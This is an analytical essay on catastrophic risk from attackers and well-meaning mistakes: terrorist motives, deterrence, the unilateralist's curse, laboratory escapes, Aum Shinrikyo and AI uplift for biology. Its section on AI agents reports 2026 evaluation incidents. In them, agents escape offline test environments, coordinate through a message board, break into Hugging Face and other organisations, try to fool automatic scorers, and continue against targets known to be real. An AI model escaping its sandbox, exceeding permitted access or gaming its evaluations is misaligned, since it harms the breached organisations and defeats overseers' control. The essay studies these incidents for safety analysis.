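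Apocalyptic terrorists believe that the world must be destroyed to be saved. Aum Shinrikyo expected a third world war and hoped to set it off. Most believers in a coming apocalypse are harmless because they expect God or some other outside force to destroy the world, so Kallenborn and Ackerman regard only the minority who would act themselves as dangerous. Apocalyptic belief is too common to be much use in predicting who will try to end the world. In a 2010 poll that Torres cites, 41 per cent of Americans said that Jesus would definitely or probably return by 2050.

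Some radical environmentalists think the rest of nature would be better off without people. The Gaia Liberation Front's manifesto calls humanity a "virus", and the Finnish activist Pentti Linkola said he would press a button and sacrifice himself if it meant millions would die. Ted Kaczynski, the American known as the Unabomber, wanted to end industrial civilization but not the human species. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement wants the species to end but rejects violence and coercion.

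Negative utilitarians hold that the aim of morality is to minimize suffering. The philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out in 1958 that this view seems to require destroying humanity, since that would end human suffering. Kallenborn and Ackerman know of no violent group that has explicitly adopted the idea.

The last class, idiosyncratic actors, consists of people with private grievances or delusions. Torres's main example is the two teenagers who killed 13 people at Columbine High School in 1999, and who could have killed hundreds more if their largest bombs had exploded. Torres thinks that this class has the most potential members and that the two teenagers would have pushed the button. But the claim about the teenagers is a guess, because they never faced that choice, and they may have hated their school without hating all of humanity.

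Torres found no notable group that wanted to kill both itself and everyone else. The 39 members of the Heaven's Gate sect who killed themselves in 1997 attacked nobody else, and Aum Shinrikyo taught that its members would survive the coming war. Known groups can be hard to classify. *Agential Risks* presents the Islamic State as an apocalyptic movement, but Torres wrote a few months later that weapons of total destruction would interfere with the group's plan to control the Middle East.

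The button test is stricter than Bostrom's argument requires. An attacker could kill 15 per cent of humanity while hoping to survive and wishing most people no harm. Torres thinks Kaczynski would probably have pushed a button that ended technological civilization, which would cross Bostrom's threshold through the loss of GDP alone. A group that wanted to exterminate one very large nation could cross it by killing enough people. More people are therefore probably willing to cause devastation than want human extinction.

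Motives also affect the choice of weapon. A radical environmental group called RISE wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a few enlightened survivors, so it needed a weapon that would leave the planet habitable. A negative utilitarian would avoid any weapon likely to leave survivors, because a catastrophe that people lived through would add to the world's suffering.

### Attacks that make other disasters worse

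Terrorists can contribute to human extinction without killing everyone themselves. Kallenborn and Ackerman distinguish an "existential attack", which is meant to destroy humanity, from "existential spoilers" and "systemic harm", which leave people more exposed to other disasters.

They judge that engineered microorganisms are the only existing weapons terrorists could plausibly use to attempt a direct attack on their own. Terrorists could also attack indirectly by provoking a nuclear war between states, perhaps by faking a warning on a missile-detection system. This would work only if political leaders responded as the terrorists hoped, probably at a time when relations were already tense.

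An existential spoiler sabotages protection against a separate danger. If an asteroid were approaching, a terrorist sympathizer at NASA could delay the mission to deflect it and cause human extinction without directly harming anyone. The sabotage might be fairly easy, but it would work only if an asteroid was on its way. Astronomers do not expect 2022 AP7, an asteroid large enough to be a threat, to cross Earth's orbit for centuries, so sabotage today might achieve nothing.

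Systemic harm is unintentional. A group might kill a limited number of people with an engineered disease, and frightened governments might then restrict biological research so severely that scientists could not stop a worse natural pandemic years later. The attackers might never have wanted the world to end, so the doomsday-button test would not identify them.

Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that terrorists are extremely unlikely to cause existential harm in the near to medium term, though it is possible in theory. A direct attack would require expertise and resources far beyond those of a typical terrorist group, while the easier methods depend on circumstances that terrorists don't control. Their judgement is qualitative, and they expect new technologies, including artificial intelligence, to lower the barriers. Their conclusion is also about extinction or global collapse, so it applies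 less to a disaster that killed 15 per cent of the world's people without destroying civilization.

### Killing everyone without wanting to

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, classify ways AI could lead to the deaths of all or almost all humans. They sort cases by whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, whether it was a state, another institution, individuals or an AI system. They put a case that fits several categories into the first one that applies.

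In the example where no one intends to destroy civilization, machines gradually take over work and politics until covering farmland with solar panels is more profitable than growing food. Most of the remaining people starve. In the example about states, governments program fleets of drones to retaliate whenever an enemy crosses certain lines, and each retaliation triggers another until the war kills almost everyone.

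Critch and Tsimerman borrow a rule from criminal law, under which a person who means to kill one victim is also a murderer if others die as a result. They therefore call an omnicide intentional even if the killers wanted only some people dead. In their institutional example, governments are at war with robotics companies, and one company releases lethal pathogens after secretly developing a vaccine for its employees. It hopes to use the vaccine to bargain for their safety, but this fails and most of humanity dies. The company does not want to end the human species, so it would have no reason to push Torres's button. It takes the risk because it expects its own people to be safe.

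Critch and Tsimerman list four motives an individual might have for destroying civilization: punishing humanity for its past evils, making room for AI without human flaws, ending human suffering, and feeling the greatest possible power over others. Torres's four classes do not include the wish to make room for AI. Critch and Tsimerman's imaginary plotters practise in simulated worlds until they have solved every problem with their plan, which real attackers have not been able to do. In the last example, AI systems build an economy that runs without people, then exterminate the survivors and use their bodies as raw material.

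Critch and Tsimerman offer these scenarios to answer people who ask how AI could possibly kill everyone, and do not assign probabilities to them. The scenarios illustrate why counting the people who want extinction would miss much of the danger. A company or government with limited aims might be more capable than any of those people, and might accept a risk to everyone else to protect itself.

### What past attacks reveal about motives

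The attacks of 11 September 2001, the deadliest terrorist attacks so far, killed about 3,000 people, and the anthrax letters sent soon afterwards killed five. Some people take this record as evidence that hardly anyone is both willing and able to do much worse, while others think we can learn very little from it about future attackers.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *Terrorism Is Not Effective* that terrorists rarely try to do as much damage as they could. In a database of more than 19,000 attacks, only about 35 per cent injured anyone. Murderers acting alone, with simple weapons and little preparation, have sometimes killed dozens of people, so terrorist groups could easily have killed more if that were their main aim. Gwern suggests that their members care more about companionship and the excitement of planning something spectacular, and that years of patient, solitary work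 would take away that enjoyment. Even people who sincerely want to destroy something seldom pursue that goal effectively, because they also value comfort and ordinary life.

The opposing argument is that the record of past attacks is poor evidence, because people who want to kill everyone would not yet appear in it. Someone who wants to end suffering, or to free nature from human beings, gains nothing by killing fifty people. Such an attack would only add to the misery, and it might get the attacker arrested. This person would wait until a weapon could kill everyone. Someone who reached this view through moral reasoning might also be more careful and better educated than a typical terrorist, and able to work in secret for years.

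This argument applies to negative utilitarians and some environmental extremists, but it does not explain the poor record of apocalyptic and idiosyncratic attackers such as Aum Shinrikyo and the Columbine killers, who did attack on a small scale and killed far fewer people than they had hoped to. The argument also does not show that patient extremists exist in any number, since the record would look the same if there were none.

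Police records of preparations for attacks would be better evidence than a count of deaths. If the patient extremists exist, investigators should occasionally find a skilled person with no history of violence who has spent years working towards a global catastrophe. If Gwern is right, most of the people they find should be impulsive, badly organized and quick to give up. Airline pilots' behaviour would be another partial test, because a pilot can already kill hundreds of people with little preparation. This might help researchers estimate how often people with private grievances use that power, but not how often negative utilitarians would, since they would have no reason to crash a plane.

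A survey would be of little use for estimating how many people would destroy civilization if they could. If one person in a million really would, and one respondent in a hundred says yes as a joke or by mistake, the false answers would outnumber the true ones by 10,000 to one.

Even if many people had been capable of an attack, a long period without attempts would rule out only fairly high attempt rates. Suppose that 100,000 people could have released a catastrophic pathogen at any time in the past ten years, and nobody tried. If the true rate were three attempts a year per million capable people, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of no attempts in ten years, so the absence of attempts would be strong evidence only against rates higher than that. Righetti's assumed rate for people with doctorates is ten times lower, but among 100,000 people it would still mean an attempt about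 every 33 years.

### What deterrence requires

Deterrence works by making a potential attacker expect to lose more than they would gain. The victims have to be able to identify the attacker, the attacker has to have something to lose, and the threat to take it away has to be credible. In a simple model, an attacker holds back if

A × C × L > G

where A is the chance that the victims identify the attacker, C is the chance that they then carry out the punishment, L is the loss it would cause, and G is what the attack is worth to the attacker. All four are the attacker's own estimates. If A, C or L is close to zero, making the others larger will hardly help.

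The United States and the Soviet Union met these conditions for much of the Cold War. Each would probably have known who had launched a large missile attack against it, and each had cities and a government to lose. By the mid-1960s both also had weapons that could survive a first strike, so the threat to retaliate was believable. Bostrom notes that before then American war plans had put much more emphasis on striking first in a crisis.

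Attackers become harder to identify as the number of capable actors grows. A country attacked with missiles during the Cold War would have had very few suspects. If thousands of people could make a dangerous pathogen, an outbreak would have thousands of suspects and might at first look natural. Even simple crimes can go unsolved. *Terrorism Is Not Effective* recounts that nobody has identified the person who killed seven people in Chicago in 1982 by putting cyanide in bottles of painkillers.

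When a state can't reliably tell who attacked it, deterrence can also endanger the people it is meant to protect. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe a "false-flag" attack, in which terrorists strike a nuclear-armed state and leave evidence that a rival was responsible. If the state believed the evidence and retaliated against the rival, it would start the war the terrorists wanted.

Small groups often have less to lose than states. A political group may hold back for fear of losing its supporters or ruining its cause, but an apocalyptic group has no such reason, and a person who wants to die has no reason to fear being killed. Bostrom concludes that deterrence would be inadequate for sufficiently destructive technologies, even if the police were certain to catch every attacker.

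The threat of punishment also loses credibility if the attacker expects to succeed completely, because somebody who believes an attack will kill everyone also believes no police or judges will be left to punish them. The threat could still influence an attacker who thought the attack might fail.

Deterrence would still stop some of the bombers in Bostrom's easy-nukes story. Extortionists want to live to spend the money, and people who are merely curious might not risk prison. Deterrence may also work better against groups than individuals, because only one member has to lose their nerve and inform the police. The threat of prison might not discourage negative utilitarians, but better defences could, because an attack that many people were likely to survive would no longer serve their purpose.

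### Small states

A small state is easier to deter than a small group. It has territory, a population and rulers who want to stay in power, so its enemies have something to threaten. Torres thinks North Korea's leaders, if they are rational, are unlikely to start an all-out nuclear war, because a nuclear winter could ruin agriculture worldwide and make it harder for them to control large territories.

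There are also only about 200 states. Bostrom would not be very alarmed by a handful of states being able to launch a nuclear first strike if just one in a million actors with that ability would choose to use it. He worries more about situations that would give ordinary leaders a reason to attack. A small state with a few vulnerable missiles might fire first in a crisis because it fears losing them all, and threatening it more severely could increase that fear.

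Deterrence against a small state can fail in other ways. Its government might give a weapon to a terrorist group and deny involvement, or the regime might be about to fall and have little to lose. A contagious weapon would normally endanger the state's own population, but a government that had secretly vaccinated its people would have less reason to hold back, like the company in Critch and Tsimerman's example.

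Because so few states are involved, a change of attitude in even one or two could greatly reduce the danger. Bostrom observes that the risk of a first strike would be much less alarming if nuclear rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. He thinks this would be hard to achieve, but easier than changing the minds of almost everyone in the apocalyptic residual.

### Making the residual smaller

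Ćirković proposes shrinking the residual through "antitotalitarian deradicalization and deprogramming". Bostrom doubts this would help much. He estimates that halving the residual would reduce the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only about 5 or 10 per cent.

Bostrom's reason is that nobody knows how many willing attackers it would take to devastate civilization with a future technology. The number could be anything from one to more than a thousand, depending on how deadly each attack was, and he treats each tenfold range as roughly equally likely. Halving the residual prevents devastation only if the number needed lies between half the residual and the whole of it. This factor of two covers about 30 per cent of a tenfold range on a logarithmic scale. Halving the residual therefore has about a 10 per cent chance of preventing devastation if the possible numbers span three tenfold ranges,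 and about a 5 per cent chance if they span six. Even removing nine-tenths of the residual would prevent it only 17 to 33 per cent of the time.

In Sotos's formula, by contrast, halving every actor's P roughly halves the yearly risk. The two results are compatible because the benefit depends on how many attackers there would otherwise be. Suppose attackers act independently and one attack is enough to cause catastrophe. If the expected number of attackers during a dangerous period is 0.1, halving it reduces the chance of an attack from about 10 per cent to about 5 per cent. If the expected number is ten, halving it reduces the chance only from nearly 100 per cent to about 99 per cent.

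Changing or screening people is therefore most useful while few of them are able to cause a catastrophe. Bostrom gives the example of a biological technique that at first only specialists in one type of laboratory could use. Stricter screening of applicants to those laboratories might keep the technique from destructive people for the first few years, giving governments time to prepare other defences before it became easy enough for everyone else to use.

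## Mistakes and accidents among many independent decision-makers

Screening out people with destructive motives does not stop well-meaning people who misjudge the effects of their actions. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a grazier, imported a dozen or two rabbits from England to Australia, which then had almost none in the wild. He reportedly thought that a few rabbits could do little harm and would be pleasant to hunt. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Many people could have imported rabbits, and the damage required only one of them to think it was a good idea.

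*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this case to illustrate the unilateralist's curse. When any one of many well-meaning actors can do something alone, one of them is likely to do it even if it is unwise.

### The most optimistic actor decides

In this model, N actors can each carry out an act whose true value to the world is V. Nobody knows V, so each actor estimates it with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. The errors are as likely to be too low as too high. But one actor is enough for the act to happen, so the outcome depends on the highest estimate, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high. Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse, because the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it and overpay.

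If each of N actors has a chance p of mistaking a harmful act for a good one, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N, as in Sotos's calculation.

Suppose the act's true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single actor goes ahead only if their error is greater than +1, which happens 16 per cent of the time. With five actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 58 per cent, and with 20 it is 97 per cent.

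To bring the risk from 20 actors back down to 16 per cent, each actor's own chance of going ahead has to fall below 1 per cent. That means acting only on estimates above about 1.4, instead of on any estimate above zero. If the act were truly worth +1, at least one of the 20 would still go ahead more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But a lone actor using the same threshold would pass up such an act about two times in three, so the right amount of caution depends on how many others could act.

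The curse is strongest for acts that are only slightly harmful. At a true value of −3, about one actor in 740 would go ahead by mistake, so among a thousand actors there is a 74 per cent chance that at least one would. At −5, it would take about 2.4 million actors for that chance to reach 50 per cent. Well-meaning people will therefore rarely cause a catastrophe unless their errors in estimating the harm are about as large as the harm itself.

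Errors of that size are plausible when the harm is improbable but enormous. An experiment with a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting a pandemic that kills a billion people has an expected death toll of one million. A scientist who believed the chance was one in a billion would put the expected toll at one death, and might reasonably think a modest medical benefit justified the risk.

### Ways to lift the curse

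Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which actors in this situation become less willing to act alone, and suggest three ways to follow it. One is for the actors to pool their information and reasoning before deciding. In the example with 20 actors, the average of their estimates would be wrongly above zero only about four times in a million. However, the actors may not know who the others are, and sharing the information may itself be the dangerous act, as it was for Szilard in the easy-nukes story.

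An actor who cannot consult anyone could instead ask how valuable the act would be if their own estimate were the highest of all. Bidders who understand the winner's curse lower their bids for the same reason. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that when the true values of initiatives are normally distributed around zero, the best threshold for acting is 0.54 with two actors and 1 with four. They doubt that people can do this calculation reliably in real cases, where values rarely come as simple numbers.

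The remaining option is for each actor to follow the group's decision even when they disagree with it. Letting only the tallest actor decide would remove the bias, but such a rule is unlikely to be adopted. A majority vote would work better. In the five-actor example, a majority would approve the harmful act only about 3 per cent of the time. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different sources, until they had discussed its safety. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, where participants agreed on guidelines.

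Deferring to the law works less well across countries, because the government with the most favourable view of an experiment is the most likely to allow it. A vote among governments would also fail if one of them voted but planned to go ahead regardless of the result.

Requiring everyone's consent creates the opposite problem, since the most pessimistic actor then decides. If an act is truly worth +1 and any of five actors can veto it, at least one will wrongly block it 58 per cent of the time. With 20 vetoes, this rises to 97 per cent. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council each have such a veto, although they also use it to protect national interests. Giving every country a veto over risky research would probably prevent some disasters but also block much useful medical research.

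### Objections to the curse

Many people now admired for their contribution to progress acted against the wishes of nearly everyone around them. Bostrom and colleagues mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War though most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. They concede that it is "not at all clear" that following their principle would have made history better. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* takes this concession as a reason to reject their conclusion. Bostrom and colleagues suggest, however, that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies were so deferential to authority that some extra unilateral action may have been useful.

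History is fair evidence about the risk from leaks and inventions whose harm was limited, but poor evidence about the risk from acts that could destroy civilization, because if one had done so, nobody would be here to study it.

Another essay, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, disputes the common impression that the curse applies to all agents. This is consistent with the model, in which the curse affects actors who take their own estimates at face value, but those who account for the other actors can avoid most of the damage.

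The assumption that errors are independent is more questionable. Scientists in the same field read the same papers and learn from the same teachers, so they often make the same mistakes. Suppose that half the variance in the 20 actors' errors comes from a source they all share. The chance that somebody carries out the harmful act then falls from 97 to about 65 per cent, as if there were about six independent actors. But shared errors make consultation less useful, because the average of the 20 estimates would be wrong about 8 per cent of the time instead of four times in a million.

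### Disputes over publication

The curse applies readily to publishing because one publisher is enough to release information and nobody can take it back. Until the late 1970s, only four governments are thought to have known how a hydrogen bomb works, and each kept it secret. The staff of the *Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too early to say whether this was a mistake.

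A well-known dispute in biology began in September 2011, when the virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made the H5N1 bird flu virus contagious between mammals. *Rethinking Gain-of-Function Experiments in the Context of the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports that about 60 per cent of people known to have caught H5N1 had died, but the virus could not spread from person to person. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's laboratory had reached a similar result by a different method. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* says that a US government advisory board recommended against publishing either laboratory's paper. Researchers declared a moratorium on similar work, a long series of government meetings followed, and both papers were eventually published.

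Supporters of the work hoped to learn whether H5N1 could become a pandemic virus naturally, while critics feared accidents and misuse. The case resembles the unilateralist's curse in some ways, since a single laboratory was enough to create the risk and many experts thought the work unwise. But the US government had funded it, so the researchers were hardly defying their institutions. Suppressing one paper would not have kept the finding secret for long, because two laboratories had reached the same conclusion. Nobody knows the research's true value, so it is unclear whether the optimists or the pessimists were mistaken.

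Similar experiments followed with other types of influenza. *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* argues for stricter ethical review of any work with agents that spread easily between people, cause serious disease, face no existing immunity and differ genetically from those already circulating. Such a review would take the decision away from the most optimistic laboratory, but only in countries that adopted it.

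### Laboratory escapes and the 1977 influenza

A pathogen can escape by accident without anyone deciding to release it or misjudging the value of doing so. In 1978 smallpox killed a medical photographer who worked at the University of Birmingham, in the same building as a laboratory that studied the virus. The following year, anthrax from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people, and for years Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. *From where did the 2009 'swine-origin' influenza A virus (H1N1) emerge?* notes that viruses have escaped even from high-security laboratories.

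None of those escapes caused a pandemic, but another may have done so in 1977. H1N1 influenza had circulated for about four decades after 1918, then disappeared during the 1957 pandemic. *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences* describes its return. Scientists isolated the virus in China's Liaoning province and in Tientsin in May and June 1977, and the Soviet Union reported it to the World Health Organization that December. It mostly infected people under 20, who were too young to have been exposed to H1N1 before. Its genes were almost identical to those of strains collected in 1950.

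Influenza viruses change quickly as they reproduce, so one that had circulated in people or animals for 27 years should have looked quite different. The obvious explanation is that this virus had spent most of that time in a freezer. It could have infected a laboratory worker by accident, or escaped during a trial of a live vaccine, which contains a weakened virus.

*Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* favours an incompletely weakened vaccine strain as the explanation. Researchers were already working on live vaccines, and an H1N1 outbreak at Fort Dix, a US Army base, had prompted a large American vaccination programme in 1976. A Chinese or Russian vaccine facility could plausibly have thawed an old strain in response. This fits the timing, but the evidence is circumstantial. Genetic analysis cannot distinguish a vaccine trial from a laboratory accident,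 because both would begin with the same frozen virus.

Some scientists suggested natural origins for the virus, such as dormancy in an unidentified animal. A 2006 paper proposed that migratory birds had picked it up from Siberian lakes, where ice might have preserved it, and reported finding an H1N1 virus in meltwater. Two years later, critics showed that the meltwater strain had leaked from a laboratory. The evidence that people stored the virus is therefore much stronger than the evidence about who stored it and how it got out.

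Chinese and Soviet virologists denied an accident, and Western scientists avoided the subject to protect cooperation during the Cold War. The people best placed to investigate a laboratory escape often have reasons not to, which also makes accident rates hard to estimate. A worldwide rate would require counts of infections and of the people or laboratories doing dangerous work, and neither count is reliable.

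Poor reporting matters because even a small accident rate adds up across many laboratories and years, as in Sotos's formula. If staff reported only a fifth of infections, an estimate based on their reports would be a fifth of the true rate.

### AI agents that left their tests

In 2026 several AI companies discovered that AI agents (copies of a model that can take actions on a computer) had broken into real organizations' computers during testing. Nobody had meant the agents to reach those targets.

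The largest case happened in July, while OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents meant to work alone and offline found ways to communicate and reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Impossible tasks seem to have contributed. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

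Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of the research organization Redwood Research examined the incident from inside OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' written reasoning suggests that most wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They expected the scorer to check how they had obtained their answers, partly because they had read a public paper about the test. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

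The investigators warn that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records, and that those agents made errors. The agents were also copies of a model that had taken part in the attack.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several earlier warnings and failed to act on them. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what this meant.

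The incident led Anthropic to check its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which covered 141,006 test runs. Models broke into a total of three organizations in six of those runs, or about one run in 23,500. Anthropic had told the model in each run that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the connection open.

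Four of the six runs used Claude Opus 4.7, and in all four the model recognized that its target was real but continued. A newer model, Mythos 5, convinced itself that it was in a simulation and published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. The newest model stopped when it found evidence that its target was real. Anthropic cautions that these were different incidents rather than a controlled comparison, so they are only weak evidence that newer models behave better.

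*AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) counts five known cases across OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in July and August. It also reports that agents took unauthorized actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs in a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute. This rate is far higher than Anthropic's, but the two figures come from different tests and measure different things.

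More cases came to light in the autumn. According to iAfrica's *India Says AI Agents From Multiple Providers Accessed Personal and Confidential Data*, OpenAI apologized to Australia in September after its agents accessed four government websites. In October, India's cybersecurity agency said that several AI companies had disclosed similar intrusions into Indian organizations. The Straits Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms’ live systems, government says* (2026) reports that none of the Indian victims had noticed the intrusions. Anthropic had managed to contact two of its three victims, and they had not noticed either. The public therefore knows about many of these cases only because the companies responsible looked for them and chose to report them.

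Disclosures of harmful actions by AI agents are often late and incomplete. Manifold Security, a company that sells AI security products, collected 59 public incidents from July 2025 to September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions their operators had not intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) reports that the median delay before disclosure was 70 days. Fewer than a quarter of the disclosures fully explained the cause, and only 12 per cent gave the exact model and version.

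### Are a thousand copies one actor or many?

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July tests, nearly all copies of a few models. They worked like many separate searchers looking for a way into Hugging Face. One agent found working login details, another gained control of a server, and each shared its discovery with the rest. Running the same model a thousand times on different tasks makes a rare discovery much more likely, and one discovery can be enough for all the copies.

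The copies were much closer to a single actor when deciding whether to attack. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack joined it. They describe only one that refused entirely. Another agent vetoed a plan to email a stranger for access to data, and the agent that had proposed the plan obeyed.

The model of the unilateralist's curse gives a rough estimate of this. If 1,000 copies assess an act with a true value of −1, and any two copies' errors have a correlation of 0.9, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 51 per cent, roughly the same as with four independent actors. The correlation is only an illustration, since nobody has measured it for these models.

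Shared training may not be the only reason the agents behaved alike. They read one another's messages, and one agent decided to continue partly because its peers were already taking part. Keeping agents apart would make their decisions more independent if imitation was the main cause, but if the cause was a flaw in the model, separate copies would still make the same mistake and the developer would have to correct the model.

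When agents share a flaw, their accidents also happen in clusters, with no trouble for months and then hundreds of agents misbehaving in the same week. But these accidents are easier to stop, because one company can shut down every copy it runs, as OpenAI did when it ended the tests and quarantined the model mainly responsible.

That advantage disappears when many different people run the agents. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026) covers an October breach at WorkOS, a software company. WorkOS said a security researcher had come forward to explain that an AI agent had escaped the researcher's test environment and reached the company by accident. If that account is right, stricter controls at the large AI companies' test sites would not have contained the agent, because one person was running the test elsewhere.

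## What small groups have been able to do, and how AI changes it

Malice or a mistake can lead to catastrophe only if somebody has the means to cause one. In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Bleek counts only two known cases in which people acting outside any government tried to make and release anthrax or an airborne biological weapon. The first, Aum Shinrikyo's programme in the early 1990s, hurt nobody. The second, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people.

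### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum had far more money and people than most terrorist groups. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members and two dozen properties in Japan, and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. It spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons and bought a surplus military helicopter from the former Soviet Union. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral work in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor.

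Between 1990 and 1993 the sect produced many tonnes of what it hoped was botulinum toxin or anthrax, and released material in and around Tokyo. Nobody is known to have fallen ill. One member reportedly slipped into a tank of the supposed toxin and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of poisoning.

Most of what is known about the programme comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), for which Danzig, Sageman and Leighton spent several years on the case and interviewed members in prison. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that project, thinks the sect most likely never obtained a dangerous strain of either bacterium. He expects that even with one, the sect would have struggled to grow it, members would have infected themselves, and the crude equipment would have made few other people ill.

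Aum had more success with chemical weapons than with biological ones. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig explains the difference by saying that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, but making biological weapons takes "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab". Chemical weapons do not reproduce, however, so the ones Aum was able to make could not spread by themselves.

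The sect also avoided having to recruit large numbers of people who wanted to commit mass murder. About a dozen members of the inner circle carried out the attacks, while ordinary members staffed the production sites, often without knowing what they were making. The inner circle had moved towards mass murder gradually. They first secretly disposed of a body after an accidental death, then killed a member who wanted to leave. Each crime made it harder for the others to walk away. A group may therefore need only a few people who intend mass murder if it can get many others to help without knowing it.

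The need for secrecy seriously hindered Aum's weapons work. Its members avoided legitimate suppliers of bacteria because investigators might have traced an order, and this may be why they ended up with useless material. In late 1990 police arrested three of the leaders for fraud over a land purchase. The police knew nothing about the weapons, but the sect took the arrests as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled its laboratories. It did not resume serious biological work until 1992.

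The police missed a good chance to find Aum's biological weapons programme. Neighbours of one Aum building complained about a foul smell, and officers took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack in 1995. Bleek concludes that a failed attack may warn of a more successful one, because Aum kept trying after every failure. He also cautions against generalizing from such a strange group. Aum failed partly because biology is hard and partly because its members were careless and impatient, and another group might be more careful and patient.

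### The anthrax letters

The person who sent the 2001 letters had the skill that Aum lacked. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at a US Army laboratory, sent them and acted alone. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so the case never went to trial. If the FBI was right, one experienced researcher with access to a government laboratory did more harm with a biological weapon than a sect with thousands of members.

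The attack still fell far below Bostrom's threshold. Anthrax rarely spreads between people, so the letters could harm only those who came into contact with the spores. We also don't know how many people the sender wanted to kill. The case shows that a single person can produce a dangerous agent, but it is poor evidence about what such a person could do with a contagious one.

Skill and willingness rarely occur together, as they did in 2001. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the researcher David Manheim says the first question about terrorism should be why there is so little of it. He answers that most people do not want to commit terrorism, and those who do seldom have the expertise and resources.

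As a rough calculation, suppose one person in a million is willing, as Bostrom finds plausible, and about 89,000 people are able to start an epidemic, as Righetti estimates. If willingness is unrelated to skill, the expected number of people worldwide with both is about 0.09. If a new tool made one person in a hundred able, that number would rise to 80. The first figure is probably too low, because a willing person can study for years or recruit an expert, as Aum did. But the increase explains why Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, fears that AI could give malicious people of average ability the skill they lack.

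### Why a published recipe is not a capability

Scientists have published the methods for much difficult laboratory work, but most readers could not repeat it because they lack tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people gain through practice and find hard to write down. For example, the head of Aum's biological programme had trained with viruses, and Bleek thinks he lacked the tacit knowledge needed for bacteria.

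A written method describes what happens when everything goes well, and seldom covers every way a step can go wrong or how to tell a slightly odd result from a useless one. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, knowing why an experiment failed and how to fix the next one is an essential skill that nobody can learn from a textbook alone.

Being able to diagnose a failure can matter more than being good at any of the steps in a project. Suppose a project has ten independent steps, and a beginner gets each one right 80 per cent of the time. The beginner will get through all ten without a mistake only about 11 per cent of the time. A beginner who learns only at the end that something went wrong has to start again each time, and will need about 93 steps of work on average to finish. An expert who fails just as often, but notices each failure at once and repeats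 only that step, will need about 12 or 13.

Jia, Bostock and Mak of SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, complain in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that people use "tacit knowledge" for skills that differ enormously in difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while adapting a method to new conditions takes months to years and solving undocumented problems takes years. They regard expert judgement as a real barrier but basic laboratory skill as a weak one, and argue that some kinds of misuse would require only the basic skill.

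Their evidence is that very many people have acquired it. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022, and 7,500 students a year take part in iGEM, an international competition in genetic engineering. But most of those students have teachers and equipment, and don't need to hide. Aum had money and equipment, but its members could not ask an outside expert why their work kept failing, which is the sort of question people now ask AI models.

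### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

"Uplift" is how much more a person can achieve with a tool than without it. To measure the uplift from AI, researchers need to compare people who have access to AI with similar people who do not. A model's score on a biology exam does not measure uplift, because a person using the model may ask the wrong questions, believe a wrong answer or make a mistake in the lab.

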